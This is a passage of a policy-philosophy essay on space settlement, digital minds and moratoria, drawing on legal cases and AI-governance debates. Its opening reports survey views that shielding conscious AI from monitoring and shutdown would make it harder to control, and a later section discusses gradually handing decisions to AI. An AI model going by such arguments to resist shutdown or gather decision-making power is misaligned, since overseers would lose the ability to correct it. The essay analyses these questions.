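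Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey pointed out that monitoring and shutdown might harm a conscious AI, and that protecting it from them would make it harder to control. A rule against deleting digital minds would therefore make creating them harder to undo. Other participants worried that early safety rules could ignore the interests of digital minds and later prove hard to change.

### The statement on superintelligence

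The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, organised a much broader appeal about capability. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported it on October 22, 2025. The signatories want governments to forbid the development of superintelligence until scientists have reached a wide consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the public firmly supports it (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Over 50,000 people had signed by the time AI Safety Newsletter covered the statement, including AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and public figures as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

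Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. For a drafter it is still a moratorium, because it forbids an act until certain conditions are met. The text does not specify who would decide when they are met. A drafter would have to choose which scientists count, how large a majority makes a consensus, and whether the public means voters in the developer's country or everyone the result would affect.

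In a poll of Americans that the institute published alongside the statement, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, since people can reject the status quo for many reasons or have no opinion.

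Metzinger's ban and the signatories' ban overlap little. The signatories' ban would allow the company in the referendum to make 16.8 billion conscious minds of ordinary ability, while Metzinger's would allow a superintelligence if nobody had reason to think it could feel.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to begin by building an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt frontier AI worldwide. Governments would then halt the work until researchers had justified confidence that it could resume without catastrophic risk, which might take decades. Barnett and Scher rate the plan's risks of war, misuse and loss of control as low, but its risk of a bad lock-in as medium. An off switch would suit a framework quite well, because an assembly could build it without first agreeing whether to use it.

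### Surrendering decisions to AI

In November 2026, leading AI companies publicly debated whether humans should willingly step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box", as Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Some people at Anthropic reportedly thought that sufficiently advanced AI might eventually take over some decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against losing "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

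Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". The Straits Times noted that he did not address his own earlier remarks on the subject. He also accused his rivals of relying on slogans. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suleyman, who had called welfare research dangerous, agreed with Amodei about who should govern, despite their disagreement about the welfare of AIs.

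All these executives publicly oppose letting AI govern, but they have not settled what counts as governing. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), Amodei distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole piece of software, where he thinks more independence for AI is often clearly desirable. He also said it may make sense to limit how far AI can develop more powerful AI by itself.

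The distinction is sensible for a car, but an assembly could hand over its work one task at a time. An AI might summarise the evidence for the delegates, then draft the bill, then predict its effects, and eventually recommend how to vote. The delegates could take back any of these tasks at first, but after twenty years nobody might be left who could write a bill without help. An official would need to keep a running total here too, and could test it by having the assembly do some of its work unaided every year.

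Voters seem to want people to keep this role. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that more than eight in ten of the 1,004 likely American voters surveyed in February 2026 backed human oversight of AI systems. But the poll offered pairs of opposing statements, so respondents could not easily express a mixed view like Amodei's.

### The case for creating successors

Successors might be better than people, or at least much happier. Shulman and Bostrom explain why human pleasure may be so weak compared with pain. A few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from having any more offspring, and no single meal improves its chances of reproducing by nearly as much, so evolution favoured agonising burns more strongly than ecstatic meals. Engineers would not have to copy that imbalance, and they could also make minds that begin life with extensive moral knowledge and a steady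 wish to act on it. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that people should create superintelligent digital minds and let them play a major role in shaping the future.

On many moral views that value new happy lives, permanently failing to create successor minds would be a catastrophe comparable to extinction. A common reply, in the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan, is that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". If that is right, no one loses anything when a mind is never created. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version of this view would also give people no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. A milder view gives strong reasons to avoid creating miserable lives but none to create happy ones. This view fits well with Metzinger's moratorium.

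The test for acts that foreclose options favours waiting to create successor minds, provided that the wait ends. A developer could store a digital mind's design and start the same mind ten years later, whereas a couple who put off having a child for ten years will have a different child. The digital mind would lose its first decade and perhaps nothing else, while creating it now would commit everyone to living with it. The argument fails if the ban never ends, because the stored minds would then lose their whole lives.

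Shulman and Bostrom think humans and digital minds could both do well from a bargain that gives digital minds 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. The human share would still be large, since a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output is about 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Making the bargain last would be harder. By month 24 of the referendum, the copies could repeal it with their own votes, so humans would want it firmly in place before the copies existed. Humans would then be setting terms for minds that, as Metzinger says of future self-conscious machines, have no representation in any country's politics. Bostrom and Shulman want the largest AI organisations to appoint someone to represent the interests of digital minds, and the assembly could do the same before it votes on how many of them anyone may create.

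## Working out what silence permits

An assembly could agree terms with digital minds only if it voted before anyone made billions of them. A company that made them before the vote could simply argue that no article forbade it, so it was allowed. A drafter who leaves a subject out of the framework, hoping that silence is neutral, may be relying on the same reasoning. Whether the defence works depends on what "allowed" means.

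### Two kinds of permission

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished two senses of "permitted". An act is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it, and strongly permitted if the authority has, roughly, considered it and decided to allow it. Lawmakers can't list every act in advance, because people keep inventing new ones. Nobody could have ruled on distilled alcohol, for example, before someone discovered distillation. Every legal code therefore leaves many acts weakly permitted only because nobody had thought about them. In the sample draft, launching self-replicating probes is one of these acts.

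The company's defence moves from weak permission, which is the absence of a ban, to strong permission, which other people have to respect. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought this step was harmless, because he took "whatever is not forbidden is permitted" to be true by definition. Navarro (2024), in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, objects that a definition cannot decide a dispute. If "permitted" means only "not forbidden", the principle means only that what isn't forbidden isn't forbidden, which gives a judge no reason to protect the company. According to Spector (2013), in *La clausura interna de los sistemas normativos*, Eugenio Bulygin, who had worked on the same problem with Carlos Alchourrón, likewise held that only explicit permissions can close the gaps in a legal system.

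Lawmakers can supply the missing step by enacting a closing rule. Navarro's example is Article 19 of Argentina's constitution, which expressly permits everything that the law doesn't expressly prohibit. Criminal law usually has a similar rule, which stops courts from punishing acts that no law had made a crime. But in a civil dispute, upholding one party's right means finding that the other party did wrong. Navarro quotes Arend Soeteman's remark that a civil court has no reason to refuse compensation merely because nobody had specifically forbidden the offence beforehand. The dispute over the probes is mostly civil. An assembly could accept that it has no grounds to jail the company's directors and still order them to give up what they took.

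The sample draft has no closing rule, and a drafter could add one in either direction. The strict version, "whatever is not permitted is forbidden", contradicts itself if people read it literally. The draft expressly permits neither launching probes nor staying at home, so the rule would forbid both. Von Wright solved this by applying the rule only to doing things, not to refraining from them. The rule would still forbid unrelated activities, such as tennis, unless the draft expressly permitted them, so a drafter would also have to limit it to a list of subjects.

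### The Lotus and Kosovo cases

On August 2, 1926, the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas and cut it in two, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested the officer who had been on watch, and a court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France argued that Turkey could prosecute him only if a rule of international law authorised it, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute him as long as no rule prohibited it.

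The Permanent Court of International Justice (1927), the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, sided with Turkey. It reasoned that the rules binding on states come from the states' own free will and that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed".

Lawyers often cite the case as authority for a general rule that whatever is not forbidden is permitted, but the same judgment also bars a state from exercising its power in another state's territory unless some rule permits it. So the court presumed freedom when a state acted at home and a ban when it acted on another state's land. The assembly is supposed to decide something close to whether unclaimed space is more like the open sea or like land that belongs to everybody. The court's reasoning also depends on the independence of states, which a company does not have.

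The Kosovo case is closer to the sample draft because its framework left a large question for later. In June 1999 the UN Security Council placed Kosovo under an interim administration and provided for a political process to determine its future status. On February 17, 2008, after the talks had failed, Kosovo's president and 109 of the 120 members of its assembly declared independence from Serbia. The UN General Assembly then asked whether the declaration was "in accordance with international law".

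In *Unilateral Declaration of Independence* (2010), the International Court of Justice treated the question as whether any rule prohibited Kosovo's declaration, and found none. The Security Council's resolution on Kosovo set up a temporary regime and contained no conditions for its final status. Nineteen days later, the Council set such conditions for Cyprus in another resolution, including a single sovereignty. The Council also addressed the Kosovo resolution mainly to UN members and officials. The court saw no sign that it was meant to stop the people who declared independence, who in its view had acted outside the interim institutions.

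A lawyer for the company could usefully cite this opinion, since setting up a process for deciding something apparently doesn't by itself forbid people to act before the process ends. But the opinion also supports a reply from the company's critics. The Security Council had not reserved the final decision on Kosovo for itself, whereas Article 3 of the sample draft gives all other questions to the assembly, "which decides". Kosovo's leaders also waited until negotiations had failed, while the company launched three years into an unfinished deliberation. I think the critics have the better argument, but a drafter could make it unnecessary by stating whom the framework binds and that nobody may settle a deferred question alone.

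The court noted that an act can comply with international law without being the exercise of a right, and it took no position on whether Kosovo had become a state. Judge Bruno Simma agreed with the result but disliked the method. In *Declaration of Judge Simma* (2010), he complained that the court had leapt "straight from the lack of a prohibition to permissibility". He wanted it to consider degrees of non-prohibition, from "tolerated" to "permissible" to "desirable", and the possibility that the law is deliberately silent on some acts. A tolerated act would be "not illegal" without necessarily being legal. His complaint is slightly unfair, since the court had itself separated lawful acts from rights, but it matters in practice because a first mover would quote the court's conclusion and leave out the qualification.

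The silence of officials can matter as well as the silence of the text. Between 2002 and 2005, the UN's Special Representative in Kosovo declared several of the assembly's moves towards independence to be beyond its powers. He did not react to the 2008 declaration, and the court took this as a sign that he didn't regard it as an act of the institutions he supervised. Tomka (2010) insisted in *Declaration of Vice-President Tomka* that the Security Council's silence did not imply approval. If an enforcer lets the probes leave, whoever is in charge of it would be wise to put on record that they haven't approved the launch.

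### Freedom to launch and a right to keep

In 1913 the American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld showed that lawyers use the word "right" for several different relations between people. A person has a *liberty* to do something if they owe nobody a duty not to do it. They have a *claim* if somebody else owes them a duty. A *power* is an ability to change other people's legal position, as an owner does by selling a house, and an *immunity* is protection from others changing one's own.

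Suppose two companies send landers to the same sunlit crater rim on the Moon. Each is at liberty to land there and neither has to let the other win, so the loser can't complain about losing the race. But the winner's liberty to land does not oblige the loser to stay away from the rim afterwards, just as sitting on a public beach doesn't give someone the right to keep others off it.

| What the company might have | What it would mean for the probes | Where the sample draft provides it |
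|---|---|---|
| Liberty | Launching them breaches no duty | The lack of a ban, unless Article 3 implies one |
| Claim | Others must not interfere with them | Article 1, if interference is an attack |
| Power | Arriving first makes latecomers trespassers | Nowhere |
| Immunity | The assembly cannot take the gains away | Nowhere |

Silence gives the company at most a liberty, but the company would need both the power and the immunity to own a star system in the ordinary sense.

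### Whether enforced peace protects whoever arrives first

But the company may not need to own anything. Article 1 forbids attacks, and the enforcer is strong enough to make the ban effective. If nobody may use force to remove the probes, the company can stay as long as it likes. It then has most of what an owner has, even though no rule gave it title. Without the framework, rivals might have driven the company out, or threatened to, and it might have shared the territory to avoid a fight. On this argument, if the framework has no rule on settlement, a ban on force favors whoever moves first, because it removes the main check on them.

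This concern also applies within the solar system. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* points out that a party that outgrew its rivals by taking the solar system's resources first would not need military action. Article 1 would therefore protect its growth as long as it stayed peaceful.

The voting rule strengthens the company's position because the default again determines which side needs a two-thirds majority. If the 180 delegates split evenly, the company's supporters could not have approved the launch, but its opponents could not make it withdraw.

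The argument needs several premises, and each can fail:

- *Settling is not itself an attack.* One reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* asked whether trespassing or squatting counts as violence. If the framework treated space as everyone's property, taking part of it might breach Article 1, and the enforcer could stop the company on that ground.
- *Removing the settler is an attack.* This is plausible if the settlement has residents, and less so if it contains only machines that feel nothing.
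- *Latecomers cannot use the same place.* Article 1 binds the company too, so it may not shoot at a rival that lands on the next asteroid. Peace protects only what the company physically fills or has already used up.
- *Nobody has any leverage short of force.* The assembly could tax the company, refuse to let anyone trade with it, or cut off energy that it needs from home.

The second premise is the most likely to cause trouble, because the sample draft's wording of Article 1, "No one may attack another", contains no exception for the enforcer. Read literally, it would stop the enforcer from using force against an invading army, so everybody would have to assume some exception. The company would say the exception covers only defending people under attack, while the assembly would say it covers carrying out any valid decision, including one on settlement. If the assembly is right, the argument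 that peace protects first movers mostly fails within the enforcer's reach. If the company is right, the assembly will also have difficulty collecting taxes, since governments ultimately collect unpaid taxes by seizing property.

Taxes would also share the gains without necessarily discouraging the launch. Suppose a project in the asteroid belt costs 10 units and brings in 100. Even if the assembly takes 80% of the revenue, the company makes a profit of 10. If the company thinks there is only an even chance that two-thirds of the delegates will ever agree on such a tax, it expects to keep 60 on average, for a profit of 50. To remove the profit, the assembly would have to announce a tax of at least 90% before the launch, and the company would have to believe the assembly would impose it.

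A tax would not help delegates who wanted the asteroids left alone, and it would have little effect on probes that are already forty light-years away and need nothing from home. The argument is therefore strongest for distant settlements, particularly if defence dominance holds, and for acts that use up what they take. It is fairly weak for a mine on the Moon whose owners live in Luxembourg and want to sell its products on Earth.

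### What the Outer Space Treaty left out

In the legal history behind Moon mining, governments have been dealing with silence for almost seventy years. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1 in 1957 without asking anyone's permission, and no state objected to the satellite passing overhead. *From the Romans to the Stars* (Vitoloni, 2024) explains that this reinforced the view that everybody was free to enter and use space. That freedom became a general rule within ten years, largely because no state had objected. The UN General Assembly endorsed it in 1963, and the Outer Space Treaty included it in 1967.

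Article I of the Outer Space Treaty makes space free for all states to explore and use, for the benefit of all countries. Article II prohibits "national appropriation" of space or celestial bodies through use, occupation or claims of sovereignty. Under Article VI, states are responsible for their companies' activities in space and must authorise and supervise them. A company therefore needs its government's approval even where the treaty is silent. Article IX requires states to act with "due regard" for one another's interests and to consult before doing anything that might cause harmful interference, but it does not specify whether they must change their plans afterwards.

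None of these articles specifies who owns ice or metal once somebody has dug it up. The negotiators noticed this gap. In October 1966 the French delegate asked whether "use" included exploitation, such as extracting minerals from the Moon. The Soviet delegate replied that the ban on appropriation was adequate and that it would be unwise to make rules for situations nobody could yet judge. In August, a Belgian delegate had observed that several delegations interpreted the ban, apparently without contradiction, as covering private property as well as sovereignty. But nobody added this to the text, so later governments could argue for either reading.

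The Moon Agreement of 1979 was supposed to deal with the omission. It declares the Moon and other celestial bodies the "common heritage of mankind", a phrase also at the centre of the dispute over the deep seabed. But it contains no detailed rules for mining, and the parties deferred the question a second time by agreeing to negotiate them when mining was "about to become feasible". The General Assembly adopted the agreement without a vote, but only 18 states ratified it. Vitoloni counts 17 parties in January 2024, none of them a major spacefaring nation.

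In 1979 US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told a Senate committee that the ban on appropriation covers natural resources only while they are "in place". In 2015 Congress gave American citizens and companies the right to own and sell space resources they obtain lawfully. That law remains, though Planetary Resources, a company that lobbied hard for it, has since gone out of business. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. Brazil later became the fifth country on Vitoloni's list.

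In 2020, NASA offered to buy small amounts of lunar soil from private companies after they had collected it. It signed contracts with four companies, none of which had to bring the soil back to Earth. The stated aim was to create practice that would support the American reading of the treaty. Under the customary rules of interpretation, the parties' later conduct can help establish a treaty's meaning if it shows that they agree on it. The Artemis Accords, which support the same reading, have more than 40 signatories, according to 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*.

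A handful of national laws cannot show that the treaty's more than 100 parties agree, and some parties don't. The head of Russia's space agency said in 2020 that privatising the Moon would be illegal, and Indonesia's delegation at the UN invoked the common heritage of mankind in 2021. But other states' reactions also count as practice, so a government that says nothing may strengthen the American reading, as happened with Sputnik. Small countries that depend on a spacefaring power may find it risky to object. Some lawyers would therefore give their objections extra weight and scrutinise more strictly any practice that comes only from the few states able to act. That seems fair to me, since otherwise the states that can launch rockets could change the treaty's meaning on their own.

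The treaty may also give the first company at a site some protection without giving it the land. Good sites are limited because ice lies in permanently dark craters near the Moon's poles, and only some crater rims have almost constant sunlight. The Japanese company ispace said that Japan's law would let companies operate "continuously in a fixed location" on the Moon. A rival that wanted to drill nearby would have to go through its government, which would have to consult Japan first if the drilling might cause harmful interference. That may be enough to persuade the rival to go elsewhere.

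As of 2026, there is no widely accepted international rule on who owns extracted resources. The UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space set up a working group in 2021 that plans to recommend principles by 2027. 80,000 Hours describes it as slow-moving. Vitoloni doubts that states will conclude a new treaty and would rather interpret the existing one using the Roman-law idea of usufruct, a temporary right to use somebody else's property and keep its fruits without altering its substance. This helpfully separates the right to take ice from ownership of the crater. But because the ice does not grow back, usufruct suits mining less well than it suits an orchard.

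The American reading would be harder to defend for self-replicating probes than it is for mining. Removing a kilogram of soil leaves the Moon more or less as it was. A probe that turned a whole asteroid into solar collectors would leave nothing "in place", and its builders could claim to own every piece of a body that no state may appropriate. Article II has at least limited most of the present dispute to removed material. The sample draft has no equivalent provision, so it is silent about the asteroid itself as well as the material removed from it.

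### Questions that constitutions leave open

People who write constitutions respect the Soviet delegate's reason for waiting. In *Deciding Not to Decide* (2011), Rosalind Dixon and Tom Ginsburg treat deferral as a way to cope with disagreement and lack of information. Drafters who can't agree on one subject can still adopt the rest of the document and leave the hard decision to people who will know more. They often do this with a clause that leaves a matter to be settled "by law". Unlike silence, such a clause gives the decision to the legislature, which can usually act by an ordinary majority if someone tries to exploit the delay.

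Hanna Lerner's *Making Constitutions in Deeply Divided Societies* (2011) examines India, Ireland and Israel, whose founders avoided some of their most divisive questions about religion and national identity. Israel's parliament decided in 1950 to write a constitution chapter by chapter, which helped religious and secular parties govern together. But in 1953 parliament gave rabbinical courts sole authority over the marriage and divorce of Jews in Israel, and people who wanted civil marriage had to live under that arrangement while the larger question stayed open. Deferral probably prevented a worse conflict, but it also favoured those who preferred the interim rules.

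The American territories show how much an open question can help people who are already acting. The US Constitution gave Congress power to make rules for the territories but had no clause on whether Congress could ban slavery there. Congress banned it north of the Ohio River but not in the Missouri Territory, and slaveholders moved to Missouri. By 1820 about 10,000 enslaved people lived there, roughly 15% of the population. When Missouri sought statehood, the House voted in 1819 to stop slaveholders from bringing in more enslaved people and to free, at age 25, the children of those already there. The Senate refused, and Missouri became a slave state in 1821. By then the slaveholders had votes, local power and a great deal of wealth to defend, while the people they enslaved had no say.

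In 1854 Congress let the settlers of Kansas decide whether to allow slavery. Thousands of Missourians crossed the border to vote in the election for the first full legislature. About 6,300 ballots were cast, though the territory had only some 2,900 eligible voters, and the winners legalised slavery. In 1857 the Supreme Court ruled in *Dred Scott* that Congress had no power to ban slavery in any territory. Yet opponents of slavery kept arriving in Kansas until they outnumbered its supporters, and after years of violence it entered the Union as a free state in 1861. The first movers lost because latecomers could still get there and outvote them. Settlers who set out after a fleet of probes travelling at nearly the speed of light might never have that chance.

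## Working out what a moratorium decides

To stop a company from settling the stars before anyone else can catch up, the drafters could add a fourth article: "No one may launch a craft towards another star until the assembly permits it." Until the assembly gave permission, people who want the stars left alone would get their way over people who want to settle them. The article's supporters would probably still call it neutral, because it applies to everyone, gives the stars to nobody and lasts only until the assembly votes to end it.

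### Aim, justification and effects

A rule is neutral in its aim if its makers did not adopt it to help one side, and neutral in its justification if their reasons do not assume that one side is right. It is much harder for a rule to be neutral in its effects, because it would have to leave every side's prospects roughly unchanged.

John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), asked governments to be neutral in aim but thought neutrality in effects was impracticable. Any constitution influences which ways of life attract followers and which die out, and he thought it futile to try to cancel that influence. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), distinguished two principles of neutrality. One excludes ideals of the good life from the reasons for political action. The other requires a government to offset any effect it has on people's chances of living by their ideals. Raz rejected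 neutrality as a general limit on government, but someone drafting a moratorium can still use his distinction.

Article 4 can be neutral in aim, because the drafters may only want time to think. It can also be neutral in justification if they defend it on the grounds that people have not yet agreed on a permanent decision, which both settlers and their opponents can check. If the drafters instead wrote in the preamble that settling other worlds is wrong, the article would lose its neutral justification even if its wording stayed the same.

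The article fails because of its effects, and better wording cannot fix them. A ban on launches keeps other star systems empty, which is one of the outcomes in dispute.

### Who gains and who loses by waiting

A ban favours moral views that accept delay. Caleb, a philosopher and AI governance researcher, argues in *The Case Against The Stars* (2026) that people should not begin effectively irreversible colonisation until somebody has demonstrated robust safeguards against suffering. His examples include self-replicating probes and craft that carry microbes to seed life elsewhere. Article 4 immediately gives supporters of this view most of what they ask for. People who think every year without new happy lives is a loss get their worst outcome for as long as the ban lasts. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* takes a middle position, welcoming moral reflection alongside expansion but opposing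 any reflection that delays expansion much.

How a ban affects the balance between present powers and challengers depends on its length. A country that needs thirty years to build a launcher gains a lot from a fifty-year ban and almost nothing from a five-year one. But competition would continue in everything the ban leaves out, and the richest countries could design better probes, build more computers and arrive at the eventual vote with more to offer. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* makes the rough suggestion that, when its rules are ambiguous, the ASI might do whatever a fair bargain between the world powers would produce, in proportion to how much power each has. A country that grew faster during the ban would then have more say over what the ban meant. The author also accepts that China might demand an exception for Taiwan before signing, another benefit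 that only a major power could extract.

Age matters most if the moratorium covers changes to the body. A twenty-year-old has a good chance of outliving a fifty-year ban on life extension, while a sixty-year-old almost certainly won't. A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion of Hanson's criticisms, doubts that any society could fund Alzheimer's research and still, for thousands of years, forbid everything that extended life past 120. Another reader, commenting on Hanson's own post, proposes starting with lifespans of 10,000 years and using that time to decide about the next million. A long but finite life leaves the question of immortality open, so a ban could allow such lifespans without giving up its purpose, although the assembly would then need term limits.

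### Three groups under silence and under a ban

Some invented numbers make the comparison more exact. Suppose there are three possible outcomes for other star systems: a few parties settle them early, many parties settle them later on shared terms, or everyone leaves them wild. Three groups rate each outcome from 0 to 10.

- **Settlers** can launch now. They rate early settlement 10, later settlement 6 and wild space 0.
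- **Latecomers** want a share but have no launcher. They rate early settlement 0, later settlement 10 and wild space 4, since they would rather see the stars empty than in their rivals' hands.
- **Preservers** rate wild space 10 and any settlement 0.

Before the framework, the settlers have an even chance of launching before their rivals' threats deter them. If they are deterred, later settlement and wild space are equally likely. The settlers' prospects are then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 6.5.

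If a framework bans force but doesn't address launches, the threats disappear and the settlers launch. Article 4 prevents anyone from launching, and the result then depends on how likely the assembly is to approve shared settlement later.

| Rule | Settlers | Latecomers | Preservers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No framework | 6.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Silence | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Ban, with a 50% chance of later settlement | 3 | 7 | 5 |
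| Ban that only a two-thirds vote can end (20% chance) | 1.2 | 5.2 | 8 |
| Ban that lapses unless two-thirds renew it (80% chance) | 4.8 | 8.8 | 2 |

Silence and each of the bans all change the position of at least one of the three groups. Each group has its own scale, so the scores in a row can't meaningfully be added to find the best rule. How the ban ends also matters a great deal. The preservers do much better than before if settlement needs a two-thirds vote, and slightly worse if the ban lapses by default.

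A coin toss between silence and the 50% ban would be neutral in effects, because it would give every group exactly the prospects it had before. But those prospects depended on who could threaten whom, and a framework that bans force exists partly to end that dependence. Anyone who demands neutral effects has to say which starting point the rule should preserve, and there is little reason to preserve this one.

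A drafter might do better to look for a rule that makes nobody worse off. With these numbers, no long ban can do this, because even certain settlement later is worth only 6 to the settlers. But suppose the ban is short enough that they value settlement afterwards at 9, and settlement has a 75% chance of happening. The expected values are then 6.75 for the settlers, 8.5 for the latecomers and 2.5 for the preservers. The latecomers gain far more than anyone else, so the rule still isn't neutral, but all three groups could reasonably agree to it.

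### What each side gets if talks fail

A reader of the night-watchman proposal pointed out that unclaimed space has no natural fallback if talks fail. Under a moratorium, the fallback is that nobody gets anything.

The drafters of a moratorium largely decide how a later deal will divide resources when they choose what happens if negotiators fail to agree. Suppose two countries negotiate over 100 star systems, and each gets what it would have had without a deal plus half of whatever the deal adds. If the alternative to a deal is a race in which country A would take 60 systems, country B would take 10, and fighting or haste would ruin the other 30, they agree on 75 for A and 25 for B. If the alternative is a ban, both start from zero and get 50 each. If the alternative is a division by population and B has four times as many people, B gets 80.

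Starting both countries from zero does not make them equal either, because one may mind the delay more. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model, two parties take turns making offers, and each round of delay makes the prize worth less to both. Suppose it loses 10% a round for A, whose citizens are eager to settle, and 1% a round for B. A then gets only about 9% of the prize, even if it makes the first offer. A moratorium without an end date would therefore favour patient countries in the talks as well as during the wait.

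The proposal's author is more optimistic than that reader about finding initial terms that every major power would sign. The American states compromised over representation and the slave trade because almost any union was better for them than none, and AI could help find similar deals. This gives some hope for agreement among the major powers, but the example should worry everyone else. The Constitution's compromise kept Congress from banning the import of enslaved people until 1808, and the people it harmed had no part in making it.

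### World government and conformity

Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, objects to trying to prevent irreversible change for centuries. People's small local choices tend to move together, and within a few decades they add up to changes that a society could reverse only at enormous cost. Preventing all such changes would require supervising ordinary life, whereas preventing nuclear war or a pandemic requires stopping only a few exceptional events. Hanson thinks any body able to supervise ordinary life in this way could fairly be called a "world government".

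Such a moratorium would also change the people living under it. They would get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the moratorium required a strong consensus, a small group could block every attempt, and the reflection might continue forever.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson says that ordinary competition may make values converge in the long run, but he guesses that they would converge much faster if central organisations or global mobs regulated that competition. He suspects that many people favour such regulation because they believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose a fair contest. If so, a moratorium that its supporters describe as a time for open inquiry could suppress the variety of values that the inquiry needs.

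These are strong objections to freezing a whole society, but Article 4 is much narrower. As long as fast launches need huge amounts of energy, an enforcer can stop them by watching a few very large installations, and people can go on changing their laws, families and religions. Hanson himself allows that slowing change "in a few limited areas for limited times" might be possible. Article 4 covers a limited area, but it has no end date. A moratorium on self-modification would be closer to what he fears, since its enforcers would have to watch people rather than installations.

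One participant in the online discussion proposes a similar limit for the whole long reflection, which could allow many changes that would be extremely hard to reverse and forbid only those that nobody could reverse even in principle. Another replies that if a change counts as reversible however many resources reversing it would take, perhaps only extinction is irreversible. The reply is a good reason to define the forbidden acts by what the assembly would have the resources to undo, though catching a probe forty light-years away would be just as hard under that definition.

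Other defenders say the alternatives are worse. The person who opened the discussion finds an endless reflection worrying but prefers it to destruction by AI, or to an economy of copied and edited minds in which competition erodes human values. A critic in the same thread points out that in Ord's scheme the reflection starts only after humanity has dealt with most existential risks, so it can't be credited with preventing them. This seems correct for the long reflection, but a framework that takes effect earlier, as the night watchman would, could help prevent some of those risks.

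Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that a long reflection would achieve its purpose even if somebody could arrange it. He expects that it would require authoritarian institutions to stop people from pursuing their own interests, and he thinks nobody can solve moral philosophy "in a vacuum". He also asks why humanity would ever want to stop if it could carry out a philosophy project for 10,000 years.

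The complaint about deliberating in a vacuum has some support. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restrictions on physical progress could damage people's ability to reason and improve morally. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* adds that errors build up in long arguments that nobody tests against experience. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, a chain of twenty has about a 36% chance of containing no mistake. But a ban on interstellar launches would leave people free to run experiments, start communities and raise children in new ways on Earth. It would only keep them from learning by settling other stars, and the results of that would take decades to come back anyway.

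### Whether doing nothing needs a defence

In the debate over crewed space settlement, Häyry's *Out There No One Has a Right to Die* (2026) addresses whether waiting is neutral by applying the precautionary principle to space travel. It puts the burden of proof on those who want to explore, exploit and populate space. They must show that the dangers are manageable, while their critics need only describe those dangers in a reasonably understandable way.

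Häyry's main concern is for people born on the journey, who cannot consent to it. The first travellers can, though he compares their choice to selling themselves into slavery, which John Stuart Mill thought a liberal society could prevent. An emigrant's child on Earth can move back as an adult, but a child born on the way to another star would probably die before reaching home. Häyry also expects scarce supplies and constant danger to produce strict discipline, with the ship's leaders deciding who has children and who takes on deadly work. He wants people to abandon space settlement rather than postpone it.

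Firth replies that the precautionary principle is a poor fit for long-term projects because it treats abstaining as ethically neutral. If settlement does go wrong morally, Firth blames missions whose design and governance leave out ethical and social questions, not exploration itself.

Part of the disagreement comes from the version of the principle that Häyry uses, which forbids the activity until somebody has shown that it is safe enough. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments on dangerous pathogens, quotes a much weaker version from the Rio Declaration. It says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage, so it permits precautions without requiring a ban.

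Strong versions of the precautionary principle are hard to apply when inaction is also dangerous. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* describes this problem for heritable changes to human genes. Editing may harm future generations, but refusing to edit may also harm them by leaving them with diseases their parents could have prevented. Space settlement raises the same problem. Children born on Earth didn't agree to live on the only inhabited planet, and their ancestors' caution won't protect them if a disaster destroys it.

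Häyry answers that humanity has enough resources to solve its problems at home and should do so before exploiting other worlds. This may well be right, but it is a claim about the odds of success on Earth, and he would have to defend it. Firth is therefore right that abstaining needs a justification. It doesn't follow that both sides need equally strong ones, and Häyry's point about children who can never return is a good reason to ask for a stronger justification from the people who want to go. That reason applies to ships with people aboard, but not to the company's probes unless they will create minds when they arrive.

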